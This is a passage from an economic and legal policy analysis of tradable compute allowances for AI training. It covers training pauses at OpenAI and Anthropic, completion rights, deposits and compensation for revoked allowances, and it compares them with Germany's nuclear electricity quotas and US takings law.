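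It isn't clear whether the large run had begun before OpenAI put it on hold. The August document describes it as "planned", but the September one says OpenAI "restarted" it. Either way, OpenAI lost time and perhaps had some chips sitting idle. If the run had begun, its checkpoint was also getting older.

The company mentions "great cost and delays" from its new security standards but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4m and $15m, which is at most two and a half days' rent on 100,000 chips. That estimate doesn't include the cost of the pause.

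Anthropic's case is simpler because it only postponed a start. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision, according to Amodei. There was no partly trained model to set aside, though some headlines suggested otherwise, such as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News.

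Delaying the start of a run by six weeks does much less harm than interrupting it for six weeks on day 60. During a delay, Anthropic can use the chips for something else, improve its data and adopt any better methods that appear. Neither company's experience therefore shows how much harm it does to lose the right to finish a large pretraining run. Both companies also chose when to stop and could decide when to resume.

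Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay because, as Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have had a gap before the next anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle.

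Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in the filing could bring legal trouble. The share price rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay cost little, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

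An allowance scheme would answer part of this criticism. A public register could show when a company started surrendering allowances for a large run, though not when it had meant to start. The regulator could ask developers to book their runs in advance, but a company might then book an early date just to announce a delay later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's. They could compare a company's plans with its logs. According to thezvi, the laboratories have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the promised access.

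### When to collect the allowances

If Birch hands over all 100 allowances before it starts training, a later cut can't cancel any of them. If it hands over one a day, a cut on day 60 stops the run. If the regulator collects them only at the end of the year, Birch can finish the model before then.

| Surrender | Effect of a cut on day 60 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | None, unless the regulator can reopen the account | Companies hand over allowances early to escape a cut |
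| During the run | Birch stops or buys 40 more | The holder bears all the risk of a change in the rules |
| At the end of the year | Birch can finish, then owes 40 allowances | The model exists even if Birch never pays |

Paying in advance would cost Birch only about $8m in interest. Its 100 allowances cost $600m at $6m each, and it would pay for them on average 50 days earlier than if it handed them over daily, at 10% interest. A bigger problem is that runs often change. A developer may abandon a run that is going badly, so the regulator would need to refund unused allowances. If it refunded them in full at any time, a company could hand over far more allowances than it needed and use the account to protect the extra ones from a cut.

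Daily surrender gives the regulator the most control, but it weakens a company's bargaining position once its run has started. Suppose Birch's finished model would be worth $1.5bn. Before the run, Birch has $600m of chip time to pay for, so it can afford up to $9m for each of the 100 allowances. On day 60 it has only $240m of chip time left to pay for. If the unfinished model is worth nothing, Birch can afford up to $31.5m for each of the last 40 allowances. On day 90 it could pay up to $144m for each of the last ten, and a seller could ask for nearly that much.

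Trade can protect a run in progress. On the same figures, after a general cut, Birch would outbid a company that hadn't started a similar run and could pay only $9m. That company would wait, and Birch would finish. The cut would then fall mainly on new runs, where it does the least damage, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide which runs deserved to continue. This works only if several companies are willing to sell and have enough spare allowances between them.

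Birch is less desperate to buy allowances if it can get something for its unfinished model. Suppose it could release the day-60 model for $900m, after the cost of winding it down. Finishing the run would then add only $600m, $240m of which would go on chips, so the most Birch would pay falls back to $9m an allowance. A steady learning rate would give Birch a better product and help it get more for an unfinished model, which would strengthen its bargaining position.

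### Should a run have the right to finish?

A regulator could avoid all this by granting a completion right, which lets a run already under way finish after a cut. This would save Birch's run, on which the company has spent $360m for chips and $360m for allowances. It would also make long projects easier to plan, since a company would know at the start that it could finish.

Completion rights can let developers use far more than the cap allows. Suppose the cap falls from 150 units this year to 75 next year. In late December, Alder and Birch each start a 100-unit run and use ten units before New Year. Completion rights would let them use another 180 units, more than twice the new cap. If the cap then stayed at 75 and the regulator deducted those units from it, it would have nothing to issue for two years and less than usual in the third. Cedar, which hadn't started a run, would have to wait.

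The right therefore adds to the usual incentive to hurry before a cut, and it also creates an incentive to exaggerate a run's planned size. Alder could start a 300-unit run on 31 December, use a single unit, and claim the other 299. It might not even need to lie about its plans, because a run with a steady learning rate has no natural end. Such a run is as easy to extend as it is to stop early, so Alder could keep adding data for as long as the right lasted.

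The regulator could tie protection to work already done, so that a company may use no more after the cut than it used before. Alder, having used a single unit on 31 December, could then use only one more. Birch, on day 60, could still use its full 40. Companies would have a reason to get their runs to the halfway point before the cut, but they could no longer protect a huge project by barely starting it. The regulator could reduce the rush further by counting only computing done before it announced the cut.

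Alternatively, it could protect only the wind-down. Birch would get about 15 units on day 60 instead of 40, and would end up with a weaker but usable model. A developer with a cosine schedule would benefit less, so companies would have a reason to choose schedules they can end early. If the cut is meant only to slow the industry down, this seems better than a full completion right, because Birch could still buy the remaining 25 allowances if the finished model was worth the price.

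No such right should apply when the regulator stops a run because the model itself looks dangerous. Winding down training generally makes a model more capable, and finishing the run makes it more capable still. The regulator would need the power to freeze the checkpoint and control who could copy it. It could still compensate the company for its losses without letting the run continue.

### Deposits, size limits and approval by stages

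A deposit could discourage companies from declaring runs that are larger than they intend. Suppose Birch pays a deposit of d for every unit it declares, gets it back as it uses the units, and forfeits it on any that it doesn't use. Let p be the chance of a cut, and v the value of each extra protected unit if the cut comes. If there is a cut, Birch uses the extra units. Otherwise it loses its deposit on them. Exaggerating pays if

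p × v > (1 − p) × d.

If the chance of a cut is 25% and the value is $9m, the deposit has to exceed $3m a unit to discourage padding. If the chance is 50%, it has to exceed $9m. A deposit that is large enough when a cut seems unlikely may therefore be far too small when companies start to expect one, which is when they would begin to exaggerate.

Deposits also penalise honest mistakes. If Birch's 100-unit run fails on day 40 and the deposit is $3m a unit, Birch forfeits $180m on the 60 units it no longer wants. It might continue the failed run instead, since each further day would cost $6m in chips but return $3m of the deposit, and the run might still recover. The regulator could refund deposits after genuine failures, but its auditors would then have to judge which failures were genuine.

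A limit on size is easier to enforce. If the regulator protects at most 100 units per run and one run per company, Alder can't claim 299, and the total exposure depends on the number of companies. With five companies, it is just under 500 units, still far above a cap of 75. The limit would need to be well below the size of a frontier run, which would leave the largest projects only partly protected.

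Approval by stages reduces the amount at stake each time. Birch might divide its run into 70 units of pretraining, 20 of later training and ten of testing. At the start, the regulator would guarantee the units for pretraining and testing, whatever happened to the other 20. It would decide on those after examining the base model, so a cut during pretraining would leave the regulator obliged to provide at most 80 units. This fits fairly well with Amodei's proposal that companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and that regulators have the power to stop them.

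If a review lasts 30 days and the chips sit idle, the delay costs $180m. Reviewers could start with earlier checkpoints while pretraining continues, and leave only the last tests for the end. Approval could also become a formality. Thezvi worries that a company determined to game a risk report could do so, and he doubts that the tests would have any real effect. An official who knew that delay was costing a company $6m a day might find it difficult to refuse approval.

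The boundaries between training stages would also be hard to enforce. A developer could do some of the later training early by putting example tasks into the pretraining data. It might also postpone reinforcement learning until after the release and present it as routine improvement. The regulator could limit the compute for each stage, but it would still need auditors who understood what the compute was for.

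### Withdrawing deployment allowances

Inference is much easier to interrupt than training because it has no schedule to complete. A company can reduce it from hour to hour by switching off chips or limiting how much each customer may use. The interruption doesn't make the model any worse, and the company can restore full service once it has its allowances back.

A company that lost allowances would drop its least valuable work first. Tom's Hardware estimates, based on Anthropic's filing, that the company spent $2.4bn on compute for paying customers and at most about $0.6bn on free access in the first half of 2026. By ending all free access, Anthropic could have cut its deployment compute by up to about a fifth without turning away a paying customer. A larger cut would have forced it to raise prices, answer more slowly or send some requests to a smaller model.

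Lost customers would be expensive. Anthropic took in $16.3bn of revenue in those six months, almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's compute bills are largely fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. If the regulator cut only Anthropic's allowances, many customers would probably move to a competitor. If it cut the whole industry's allowances, they would have fewer alternatives, though they could still turn to foreign companies outside the cap or run models themselves.

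Customers also need time that the company doesn't, because some use agents for tasks that last for hours. A sudden cut could stop an agent after it had changed half the files in a program. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra already interrupt some work in this way. If the monitor flags possible unauthorised behaviour, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops. For an ordinary cut in allowances, the regulator could let current tasks finish, which would use little compute because most would be over within a day.

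A business that has built a model into its product may need months to test a replacement. The regulator could therefore stop new sales first and reduce existing service on a published timetable, with longer notice for users such as hospitals. Advance notice is less dangerous for deployment than for training, because customers can't move their future use forward to avoid the cuts. The company could still use the notice period to generate training data with its own model, so the timetable should protect only outside customers. In an emergency like the July attack, the regulator could immediately suspend large groups of agents and leave ordinary conversations running.

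None of this helps if the company has published the model's weights, because the regulator would have to find everyone who runs a copy and require allowances from each of them. Requiring approval before publication would be far easier. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some of its frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic can extend that delay if the safeguards aren't ready, and can later withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls.

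## Germany's tradable nuclear electricity quotas, 2000 to 2021

Germany's nuclear phase-out involved tradable quotas, two policy reversals and a long dispute over compensation. It also left some companies with quotas they had no time to use.

### How the quotas worked

In June 2000 the German government and the electricity companies agreed to end nuclear power without fixing any closing dates. Each reactor could instead generate a set quantity of electricity from 1 January 2000, and its right to operate would expire once it had done so. Parliament put the agreement into law in April 2002. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), the German text of a later constitutional ruling, the negotiators calculated each quota as

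quota = years left of a 32-year life × yearly reference output × 1.055.

A reactor's reference output was its average annual output in its five best years between 1990 and 1999. The negotiators assumed that a reactor would normally pay for itself and earn a reasonable profit within 32 years.

Biblis A, for example, a reactor owned by the utility RWE, had begun commercial operation in February 1975, so it had a little over seven years left and received 62 terawatt-hours (TWh; one is a billion kilowatt-hours). Its reference output must therefore have been about 8.2 TWh a year. The 19 reactors together received 2,516.06 TWh. RWE received another 107.25 TWh for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had run for only 13 months before a court annulled its first construction permit. In return, RWE dropped a claim for damages against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The total was 2,623.31 TWh, or about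 262 years of output from one reactor.

A company could freely transfer quota from an older reactor to a newer one, including a competitor's. Transfers from newer to older reactors needed the consent of the environment ministry, the economics ministry and the Chancellery, unless the newer reactor was closing for good. Mülheim-Kärlich's quota could go only to seven named reactors, which did not include Biblis A. In March 2009 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed that RWE couldn't use the quota at any reactor outside the seven.

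### Did operators slow down before the 2009 election?

The quotas had no expiry date, so owners lost fairly little money by waiting to use them. An owner that left a reactor idle for a month kept the unused quota and lost mainly that month's fixed costs and some interest. Waiting could also benefit owners if a new government allowed reactors to run for longer, much as a company may wait when it expects a cap to rise. Critics accused operators of running old reactors below full power, or prolonging repairs, to keep them open until the election of September 2009.

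The 2010 extension rewarded plants that had stayed open. Biblis A received another 68.6 TWh, more than its original quota, while Obrigheim and Stade, which had already closed, received nothing. At an illustrative profit of €20 per megawatt-hour, 68.6 TWh is worth almost €1.4bn, so even a one in five chance of receiving it would have been worth about €270m.

The reactors' output is easier to establish than the reasons for it. The table combines the original quotas with the balances for August 2011 in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the English version of the same ruling. The table estimates when each reactor would have used up its quota at its reference output, and how much it actually generated up to March 2011, when the government took it off the grid.

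| Reactor | Quota from 2000 | Would have run out | Left in August 2011 | Average output, as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | 62.00 TWh | July 2007 | 2.19 TWh | 65% |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 57.35 TWh | May 2009 | None | 84% |
| Biblis B | 81.46 TWh | August 2009 | 7.82 TWh | 77% |
| Brunsbüttel | 47.67 TWh | August 2009 | 11.00 TWh | 66% |

(These estimates ignore any quota that a reactor received from another, which would mean that it generated more.)

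At their reference output, Neckarwestheim 1, Biblis A, Biblis B and Brunsbüttel would all have used up their quotas before the election, but none did. The reference was an average of good years, however, and few reactors have ten good years in a row. Neckarwestheim 1, Biblis B and Brunsbüttel had to fall only 1–4% short of it to last until the election. Biblis A had to fall short by almost a quarter, which makes its case the most suggestive of deliberate delay, although long repairs would have had the same effect on output.

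National figures don't settle the question either. German nuclear output fell from 169.6 TWh in 2000 to 163.0 in 2005 and 140.6 in 2010, according to AG Energiebilanzen's *Bruttostromerzeugung in Deutschland nach Energieträgern* (2026). The two closures caused part of the fall, and the totals don't show how much of the rest came from faults and how much from operators' choices.

The court considered the downtime of one reactor, Krümmel, which the utilities Vattenfall and E.ON owned jointly. In the almost twelve years to August 2011, Krümmel had generated only 70 TWh of its 158 TWh quota, less than eight years' normal output. The judges replied that operators had faced no deadline and could allow for technical stoppages, and they saw no sign that Krümmel's owners had deliberately undermined the phase-out. We can infer little from this about Biblis A, because Krümmel still had enough quota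 for more than nine years and so was in no danger of running out before the election.

The companies argued in court that, without the extension, Biblis A would have closed by mid-2011 with no further spending on upgrades. This fits the 2.19 TWh left in its quota, enough for about three months. The extension affected RWE's plans once it became law, but this doesn't show that RWE had slowed the reactor years earlier in the hope of getting one.

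### The extension and its reversal

The government elected in 2009 wanted to keep using nuclear power until other energy sources could replace it. A law that took effect in December 2010 added 1,804 TWh to the quotas, enough for about eight more years at reactors that had opened by 1980 and 14 at newer ones. A reactor had to use up its original quota before drawing on the addition. The government later told the court that no reactor had reached that point by early 2011.

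On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima in Japan to melt down. By 16 March the German federal and state governments had decided to take the seven oldest reactors in Germany off the grid for three months. (A court in Hesse later held that the shutdown orders for the two Biblis reactors were unlawful.) In August a new law cancelled the 2010 quota additions and permanently closed the seven reactors and an eighth, Krümmel. It set fixed closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

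Companies kept their 2002 quotas and could still transfer them, but now had a deadline for using them. The closed reactors and Mülheim-Kärlich had about 230 TWh of quota left. E.ON and a fourth utility, EnBW, could use all their quotas in their remaining reactors. Vattenfall would be left with about 46 TWh it couldn't use, and RWE with 36–42 TWh.

### Which losses needed a remedy

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the constitutional court, which upheld most of the law in December 2016. The court didn't regard the quotas as property in their own right, partly because they were worthless without a reactor. But a quota determined how long its owner could use a reactor, so it shared the reactor's constitutional protection.

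The court also did not consider the law an expropriation, because under German law an expropriation requires the state or someone else to acquire the property. Parliament had only restricted how the owners could use their property, so the state owed compensation only where the restriction would have been disproportionate without it.

| Loss | Remedy required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,804 TWh added in 2010 | No | Parliament had granted it for political reasons, and it lasted less than eight months |
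| Quotas from 2002 that Vattenfall and RWE couldn't use | Yes | They had replaced an unlimited right to operate, and competitors could use all of theirs |
| Investments made because of the extension | Yes, if made between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011 | Parliament had encouraged them |

The companies thus had no claim for their largest loss, which was more than 20 times as large as the quotas that Vattenfall and RWE couldn't use. The court accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German reactors. It still allowed Parliament to respond to greater public fear of a technology whose accidents are very unlikely but could be enormous.

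The 2002 quotas had stronger protection because Parliament had intended companies to rely on them during the phase-out. Letting Vattenfall and RWE use theirs would also have placed little burden on the public, because it would have added about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, compared with the 262 years that Parliament had originally allowed.

The dates in the last row run from Parliament's vote on the extension to the announcement of the three-month shutdown. A company that invested before the vote because the new coalition had promised an extension did so at its own risk.

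### Why selling to a competitor wasn't enough

Vattenfall and RWE could legally sell their surplus quotas, which totalled 81–88 TWh. But before the deadline, E.ON could use only about 35 TWh beyond its own quotas, and EnBW about 9 TWh. With roughly twice as much for sale as these two companies could use, the sellers would have had to compete for buyers. E.ON had between two-thirds and three-quarters of the buying power.

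The Federal Constitutional Court concluded that the two buyers could largely set the price, so the right to sell wasn't an adequate remedy. It judged each company's loss by how much of its quota the company could use in its own reactors. Parliament could extend the life of some reactors, guarantee sales on reasonable terms, or pay compensation, which didn't have to equal the full value. The court gave Parliament until 30 June 2018 to act.

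Parliament chose to pay the companies, but expected them to try selling their quotas first. The environment ministry's draft law (Bundesumweltministerium, 2018) would compensate them only for quotas that they had seriously tried and failed to transfer by the end of 2022. Vattenfall would therefore have had to guess which low offers it could safely refuse. If it accepted a poor price, it would lose money, but if it held out, the ministry might later decide that it hadn't tried hard enough.

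The law never took effect because it first needed either the European Commission's approval or a binding statement that no approval was required, and the government obtained only an informal letter. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *16th AtG Amendment* (2020) that the original violation had therefore continued, and that the law would not have remedied it even if it had taken effect.

### The 2021 settlement

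In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43bn: €1,425m to Vattenfall, €880m to RWE, €80m to EnBW and €42.5m to E.ON. Vattenfall's payment and most of RWE's were for unusable quotas. E.ON and EnBW could use theirs, so they received money only for wasted investments. The companies dropped their lawsuits, almost ten years after Parliament had imposed the closing dates.

An expert statement of May 2021, published by umweltFAIRaendern (2021), gives the rate for unused quotas as €32.22 per megawatt-hour, except for 13 TWh from Krümmel, where the rate is €19.30. EnBW would repay €13.92 per megawatt-hour on up to 2 TWh if it used that quota in its own reactor, Neckarwestheim 2. The €32.22 may be a misprint for €33.22, since 33.22 − 19.30 = 13.92.

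If so, €13.92 may be roughly what the government thought a competitor would pay, about 42% of the full rate. That would fit the court's view that selling the quota was a poor substitute for using it. This is a guess, because according to the statement, the government hadn't published the estimates behind these figures.

### Reactors compared with AI chips

Germany's experience is weak evidence of how much AI companies would hurry before a cut. Reactor operators had only days between the Fukushima accident and the first shutdowns, and reactors have little spare capacity even with years of notice. In 2021, the last year for three of the six remaining reactors, the six generated 69.1 TWh, only 7% more than in 2020, and some of that rise may reflect the recovery in demand after the pandemic. An AI company can increase training much more quickly than an operator can increase a reactor's output,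 because it can move chips from other work. It can therefore speed up before a cut as well as slow down before an increase.

AI companies would probably have less reason than reactor owners to wait for a looser cap. A reactor that used up its quota lost its right to operate, so its owner had a strong reason to save some of it. A developer that uses all its allowances can buy more or wait for the next issue. Delay may also let a competitor release a better model first, whereas a power company can usually still sell its electricity next year. The incentive would be closer to Germany's if a regulator promised extra allowances only to training runs still under way.

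Unused compute allowances also become more dangerous over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. A terawatt-hour of quota permits the same amount of electricity whenever a company uses it, so the German court could reason that the stranded quotas, about 3% of the original total, made little difference to public safety. If algorithms improve threefold a year, compute allowances worth 3% of one year's cap would do as much after four years as almost two and a half years' worth did at the start. A court might then find it much harder to say that using old allowances would do little harm.

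A company with surplus compute allowances might find more buyers than Vattenfall did. German law allowed no new reactors, so only existing ones could use the quotas, whereas an AI developer can add capacity by renting chips or building a data centre. But if a regulator also limited chips, or set a deadline only months away, a few large developers might be the only ones able to use more allowances. A regulator that plans to make allowances expire should first compare the outstanding allowances with the amount of computing companies can do before the deadline.

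Germany's transfer rule might be worth copying because it treated sales differently depending on their direction. A compute regulator could let developers sell allowances freely to those with equal or better safeguards, and require approval for other sales. That would reduce the risk of allowances moving from a careful company to a careless one, without changing how much computing each allowance covers.

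The difference between the 2002 and 2010 quotas could also matter for AI allowances. AI companies can now use as much compute as they can obtain, so their first allowances would replace an unlimited freedom, as the 2002 quotas did. If a government later loosened the cap, the extra allowances would be more like the 2010 additions, which Parliament could take back without paying for them.

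## Compensation for revoked allowances

Birch hurries to use its allowances before a revocation because it expects to get nothing for any it has left. In the two-period model, c, the regulator's payment for each revoked allowance, was zero. If the regulator promises to pay, Birch may stop hurrying or even delay using its allowances, depending on the amount.

### How a payment affects timing

Birch again has 100 allowances to use over two years, and sees a 50% chance that the regulator will revoke whatever is left at New Year. Its use this year is then

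q1 = (100 − 0.5c) ÷ 1.5,

with c in hundreds of thousands of dollars, as before.

| Payment per revoked allowance | Use this year | Left at New Year | Cost to the government of revoking | Average total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (c = 0) | 67 | 33 | Nothing | 83 |
| $5m (c = 50) | 50 | 50 | $250m | 75 |
| $8m (c = 80) | 40 | 60 | $480m | 70 |

If the regulator pays nothing for revoked allowances, Birch does computing this year that is worth as little as $3.3m a unit, and gives up units worth up to $6.7m next year. A payment of $5m per revoked allowance removes Birch's reason to use allowances early. The fiftieth unit is worth $5m in either year, so if Birch saves that allowance, it gets $5m of computing next year, or $5m in cash if the allowance is revoked.

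If compensation is $8m a unit, Birch puts off computing worth up to $6m a unit in the hope of a revocation. If none comes, it uses 60 units next year instead of 50. It would also prefer to lose its allowances, because a revocation would pay $480m and using the remaining 60 units would earn only $420m, so it has little reason to reassure a nervous regulator.

The payment that leaves timing unchanged is $5m whatever the chance of revocation. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know how worried companies are, only what an allowance would be worth without the threat. But Birch has to believe it will be paid. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance of receiving the $5m, it will use 58 units this year. Late payment has a similar effect. The German power companies waited almost ten years for their settlement, and at 10% interest $5m in ten years is worth $1.9m today. Birch would use 60 units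 this year if it expected to wait that long.

A payment of $5m per unit still leaves Birch worse off after a revocation. It gets $250m for its 50 remaining units, which would have earned $375m because the first few are worth far more than the last. The regulator could pay the average value, $7.5m per unit, but then Birch would use only 42 units this year. The timing of use depends on the payment for the last allowance saved, which can be right even when the total is too low.

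### The economic argument against paying

Economists who study compulsory purchases of land have mostly worried about owners who invest too much. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, found that paying nothing is efficient if the government's decision to take land doesn't depend on how owners use it. Full compensation is inefficient in that case because an owner who expects it can ignore the chance that a new building will be wasted.

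The same could happen with data centres. Suppose Birch can build one for $1bn, which will earn $1.6bn if its allowances survive and nothing if the regulator revokes them. If the chance of revocation is 50%, the data centre will earn $800m on average, less than it costs to build. But if the government promises to replace lost earnings, Birch gets $1.6bn either way and builds it. There is then a 50% chance that taxpayers will pay $1.6bn for a data centre that nobody can use.

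Compensation could also affect how Birch plans a training run. Suppose lowering the learning rate from the start would make the finished model worth $40m more, but would leave Birch with a model worth $300m less if the run were interrupted. If the chance of a cut is 25%, the schedule has an expected gain of $30m and an expected loss of $75m. Birch would choose it only if someone else paid for the interruption.

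Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extends the argument to policy changes generally. He sees uncertainty about what a government will do as similar in many ways to other uncertainty, which companies normally have to manage themselves. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, considers compensation alongside delayed reforms, partial reforms and exemptions for existing investments. A completion right is one such exemption.

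This argument holds in the two-period model as long as computing does no harm. Birch's computing is then worth $583m on average if the regulator pays nothing for revoked allowances, and $563m if it pays $5m for each. It makes sense for Birch to compute early when its allowances may be worthless next year, but that early computing is what the regulator wanted to prevent. With the payment, Birch has used 17 fewer units when a revocation comes. The reduction is worth the lost value if each of those units would have done more than about $2.5m of harm.

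The regulator can avoid most of the excess investment by paying only for unused allowances. Birch would receive the same $5m per allowance whether or not it had built the data centre, so the payment wouldn't encourage it to build.

Blume and colleagues found that neither rule is generally efficient when investors can influence the government's decision. AI developers could probably do so, since a government might hesitate to revoke the allowances of a company with $50bn of half-built data centres and worried lenders. Developers might then build too much even if they expected no compensation.

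Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the basic result, arguing that the compensation rule doesn't affect how much landowners invest. But in his analysis, the landowners authorise the government to acquire land. The few AI companies subject to a compute cap wouldn't be the ones deciding on it, and other taxpayers would pay most of their compensation.

### What should the regulator pay for?

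The possible payments vary widely. Suppose a general cut stops Birch's 100-day run on day 60. Birch paid $6m for each allowance, and the market price was $8m the day before the announcement. The finished model would have been worth $1.5bn, and finishing it would have cost another $240m in chip time.

| Basis of payment | Payment to Birch | How a company might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the 40 unused allowances | $240m | Using up cheaply bought allowances first |
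| Market price before the announcement | $320m | Pushing up the price |
| Costs of the first 60 days | $720m | Spending early, or continuing a bad run |
| Lost profit, if the unfinished model is worthless | $1,260m | Exaggerating forecasts |

The purchase price is the easiest value to prove, but it is soon out of date. In the two-period model, suppose Birch bought its allowances for $2m each and they would now be worth $5m each without the threat of revocation. A refund of $2m per allowance would still lead Birch to use 60 units this year.

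A promise to pay the market price for revoked allowances can keep that price from falling. In the model, the threat of revocation without compensation lowers the price from $5m to $3.3m. If companies know in advance that they will get the current price for any revoked allowance, they have no reason to sell for less, and the price stays at $5m. The regulator has to make this promise before it announces a revocation. If it decides to pay only afterwards, the price will already have fallen.

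A large holder might also manipulate the price used to set compensation. If Alder has 60 allowances and can raise the price from $6m to $7m by overpaying for five more, it spends an extra $5m and adds $60m to its compensation. The average price over the previous year would be harder to manipulate.

Paying for sunk costs would reward companies for spending money before a cut, and would let a company whose run was going badly recover everything it had spent. Lost profit is a worse basis, because it depends on a forecast by the company that wants the money. It also depends on how the company trained. If Birch could sell its day-60 model for $900m, its loss would fall from $1,260m to $360m, and the regulator would pay it $900m less than an otherwise identical developer whose checkpoint was useless.

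Some holders might not need any payment after a general cut, because scarcity would make their remaining allowances worth more. In the earlier market example, 100 allowances sell for $6m each. If the regulator takes a fifth of every holder's allowances, the price rises to $8m. A trader who had ten, worth $60m, now has eight, worth $64m. The companies that wanted to compute still lose, because they give up 20 units worth an average of $7m each. If the regulator instead took 20 allowances from Birch alone, the other 80 would gain $160m in value. A levy on their holders could pay Birch $6m for each of its 20, with $40m to spare. Kaplow's 2003 article assesses taxing the gains from a reform, among other options.

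### Free allowances, bought allowances and misconduct

A free allowance sells for as much as a bought one, so its holder has the same reason to use it before the regulator can revoke it without compensation. But compensating holders only for bought allowances might be enough to prevent a rush. Suppose Birch has 50 of each kind and would receive $5m for each bought allowance that the regulator revoked. It would use the 50 free allowances this year and save the bought ones, so its use would be the same as without any threat of revocation. If 60 of its 100 allowances were free, it would use 60, and if all 100 were free, it would use 67.

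Compensation is also easier to justify when companies bought their allowances from the government. If Alder received 90 allowances free, the government would be paying $540m to get back something it gave away. At an auction, bidders pay more if the government promises compensation. In the model, 100 allowances would raise about $500m with the promise and $333m without it, and the extra $167m exceeds the average payout of $125m. Promising to compensate holders of free allowances raises no money and gives companies more reason to inflate their use before the baseline date.

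If Alder sells Cedar an allowance it received for free, for $6m, and the regulator then revokes it without compensation, Alder keeps the money and Cedar bears the loss. The regulator could permanently mark allowances that were issued for free, so that buyers would know to pay less for them.

A company whose allowances are revoked for misconduct should get no compensation, because the payment would cancel most of the penalty. The threat of revocation is useful in this case, since a company can avoid the loss by following the rules. However, a company that expects to fail an audit in January has a strong reason to use its allowances in December. To prevent this, the regulator could freeze the company's account when the investigation opens, and pay it interest if it is found innocent. On 40 allowances at $6m each, six months' interest at 10% would be $12m. A court or tribunal should probably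 decide whether a company is guilty, because a regulator that had to pay for general cuts might be tempted to find misconduct instead.

A developer that has obeyed the rules but whose model turns out to be dangerous falls between these cases. The regulator could stop the run but let the developer keep or sell its unused allowances. The developer would bear the loss on the model, which would give it a reason to be careful about what it trained, but also a reason to hide worrying test results.

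### What American law says

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A holder's claim therefore depends first on whether an allowance is property. Congress answered that question for sulphur dioxide allowances in 1990. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* calls an allowance a "limited authorization", says it is not a property right, and preserves the government's power to terminate or limit it. Companies could still trade and save their allowances, and a power station that closed kept its allocation.

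Copying this clause into a compute law would probably defeat most constitutional claims for the allowances themselves. But the clause doesn't cover property that a cut in allowances makes less useful, such as chips and data centres.

Without such a clause, the closest guide may be *Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Association, Inc. v. United States* (Gajarsa, 2005), a decision by the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in many claims against the US government. Under a 1996 law, farmers could borrow $610 from the government for each ton of peanuts within their quotas, compared with $132 in 1997 for peanuts outside the quotas. The loan acted as a minimum price, because the government accepted whatever the crop sold for as full repayment.

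In 2002 Congress abolished the peanut quotas and paid their holders 55 cents a pound, spread over five years. It limited the new support to people who shared the risk of growing peanuts. The plaintiffs didn't qualify because they had leased their quotas to other farmers since at least 1998. They sued for the benefits they had lost and argued that the payment was below market value.

The court decided that the quotas were property, because holders could transfer them and each had an exclusive claim to support for a fixed quantity, but that the government owed nothing for abolishing them. The quotas existed only because of a government programme, and Congress can withdraw such benefits unless the law or the circumstances show that it meant them to be irrevocable. Gajarsa compares them to food stamps. Someone who steals food stamps has stolen property, but the government can end the programme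 without compensating people who expected to receive more.

The 1996 law had set the benefits for crops through 2002, and the holders argued that this made the benefits irrevocable until then. The court disagreed and took the end date as a sign that Congress intended the support to be temporary. An expiry date on a compute allowance might therefore give its holder no protection before that date. The court refused a rehearing. The holders then petitioned the Supreme Court, and the Department of Justice opposed the petition in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*.

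AI companies could argue that their case differs from the peanut farmers' because a peanut quota gave farmers a subsidy, whereas a compute cap would restrict something companies are now free to do. The German constitutional court gave more protection to quotas that had replaced an unlimited right to operate, but an American court need not follow it. Companies that bought allowances at auction could also argue that they paid the government for them. It is uncertain whether either argument would succeed.

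The government could respond that compute allowances are more like fishing licences than peanut quotas. The Federal Circuit contrasted peanut quotas with fishing licences, which lose value when the government issues more of them. A new peanut quota didn't reduce the guaranteed price for existing holders. Extra compute allowances would lower the market price, so a court might accept this argument unless the law fixed the cap.

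A company might also claim compensation for the data centre itself. The trial court in the peanut case accepted that the farmers' land and equipment were protected property, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. But a data centre that can no longer train models may still be able to serve customers, so its owner might struggle to show that the cut in allowances had destroyed most of its value.

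### Unused fishing quotas in England

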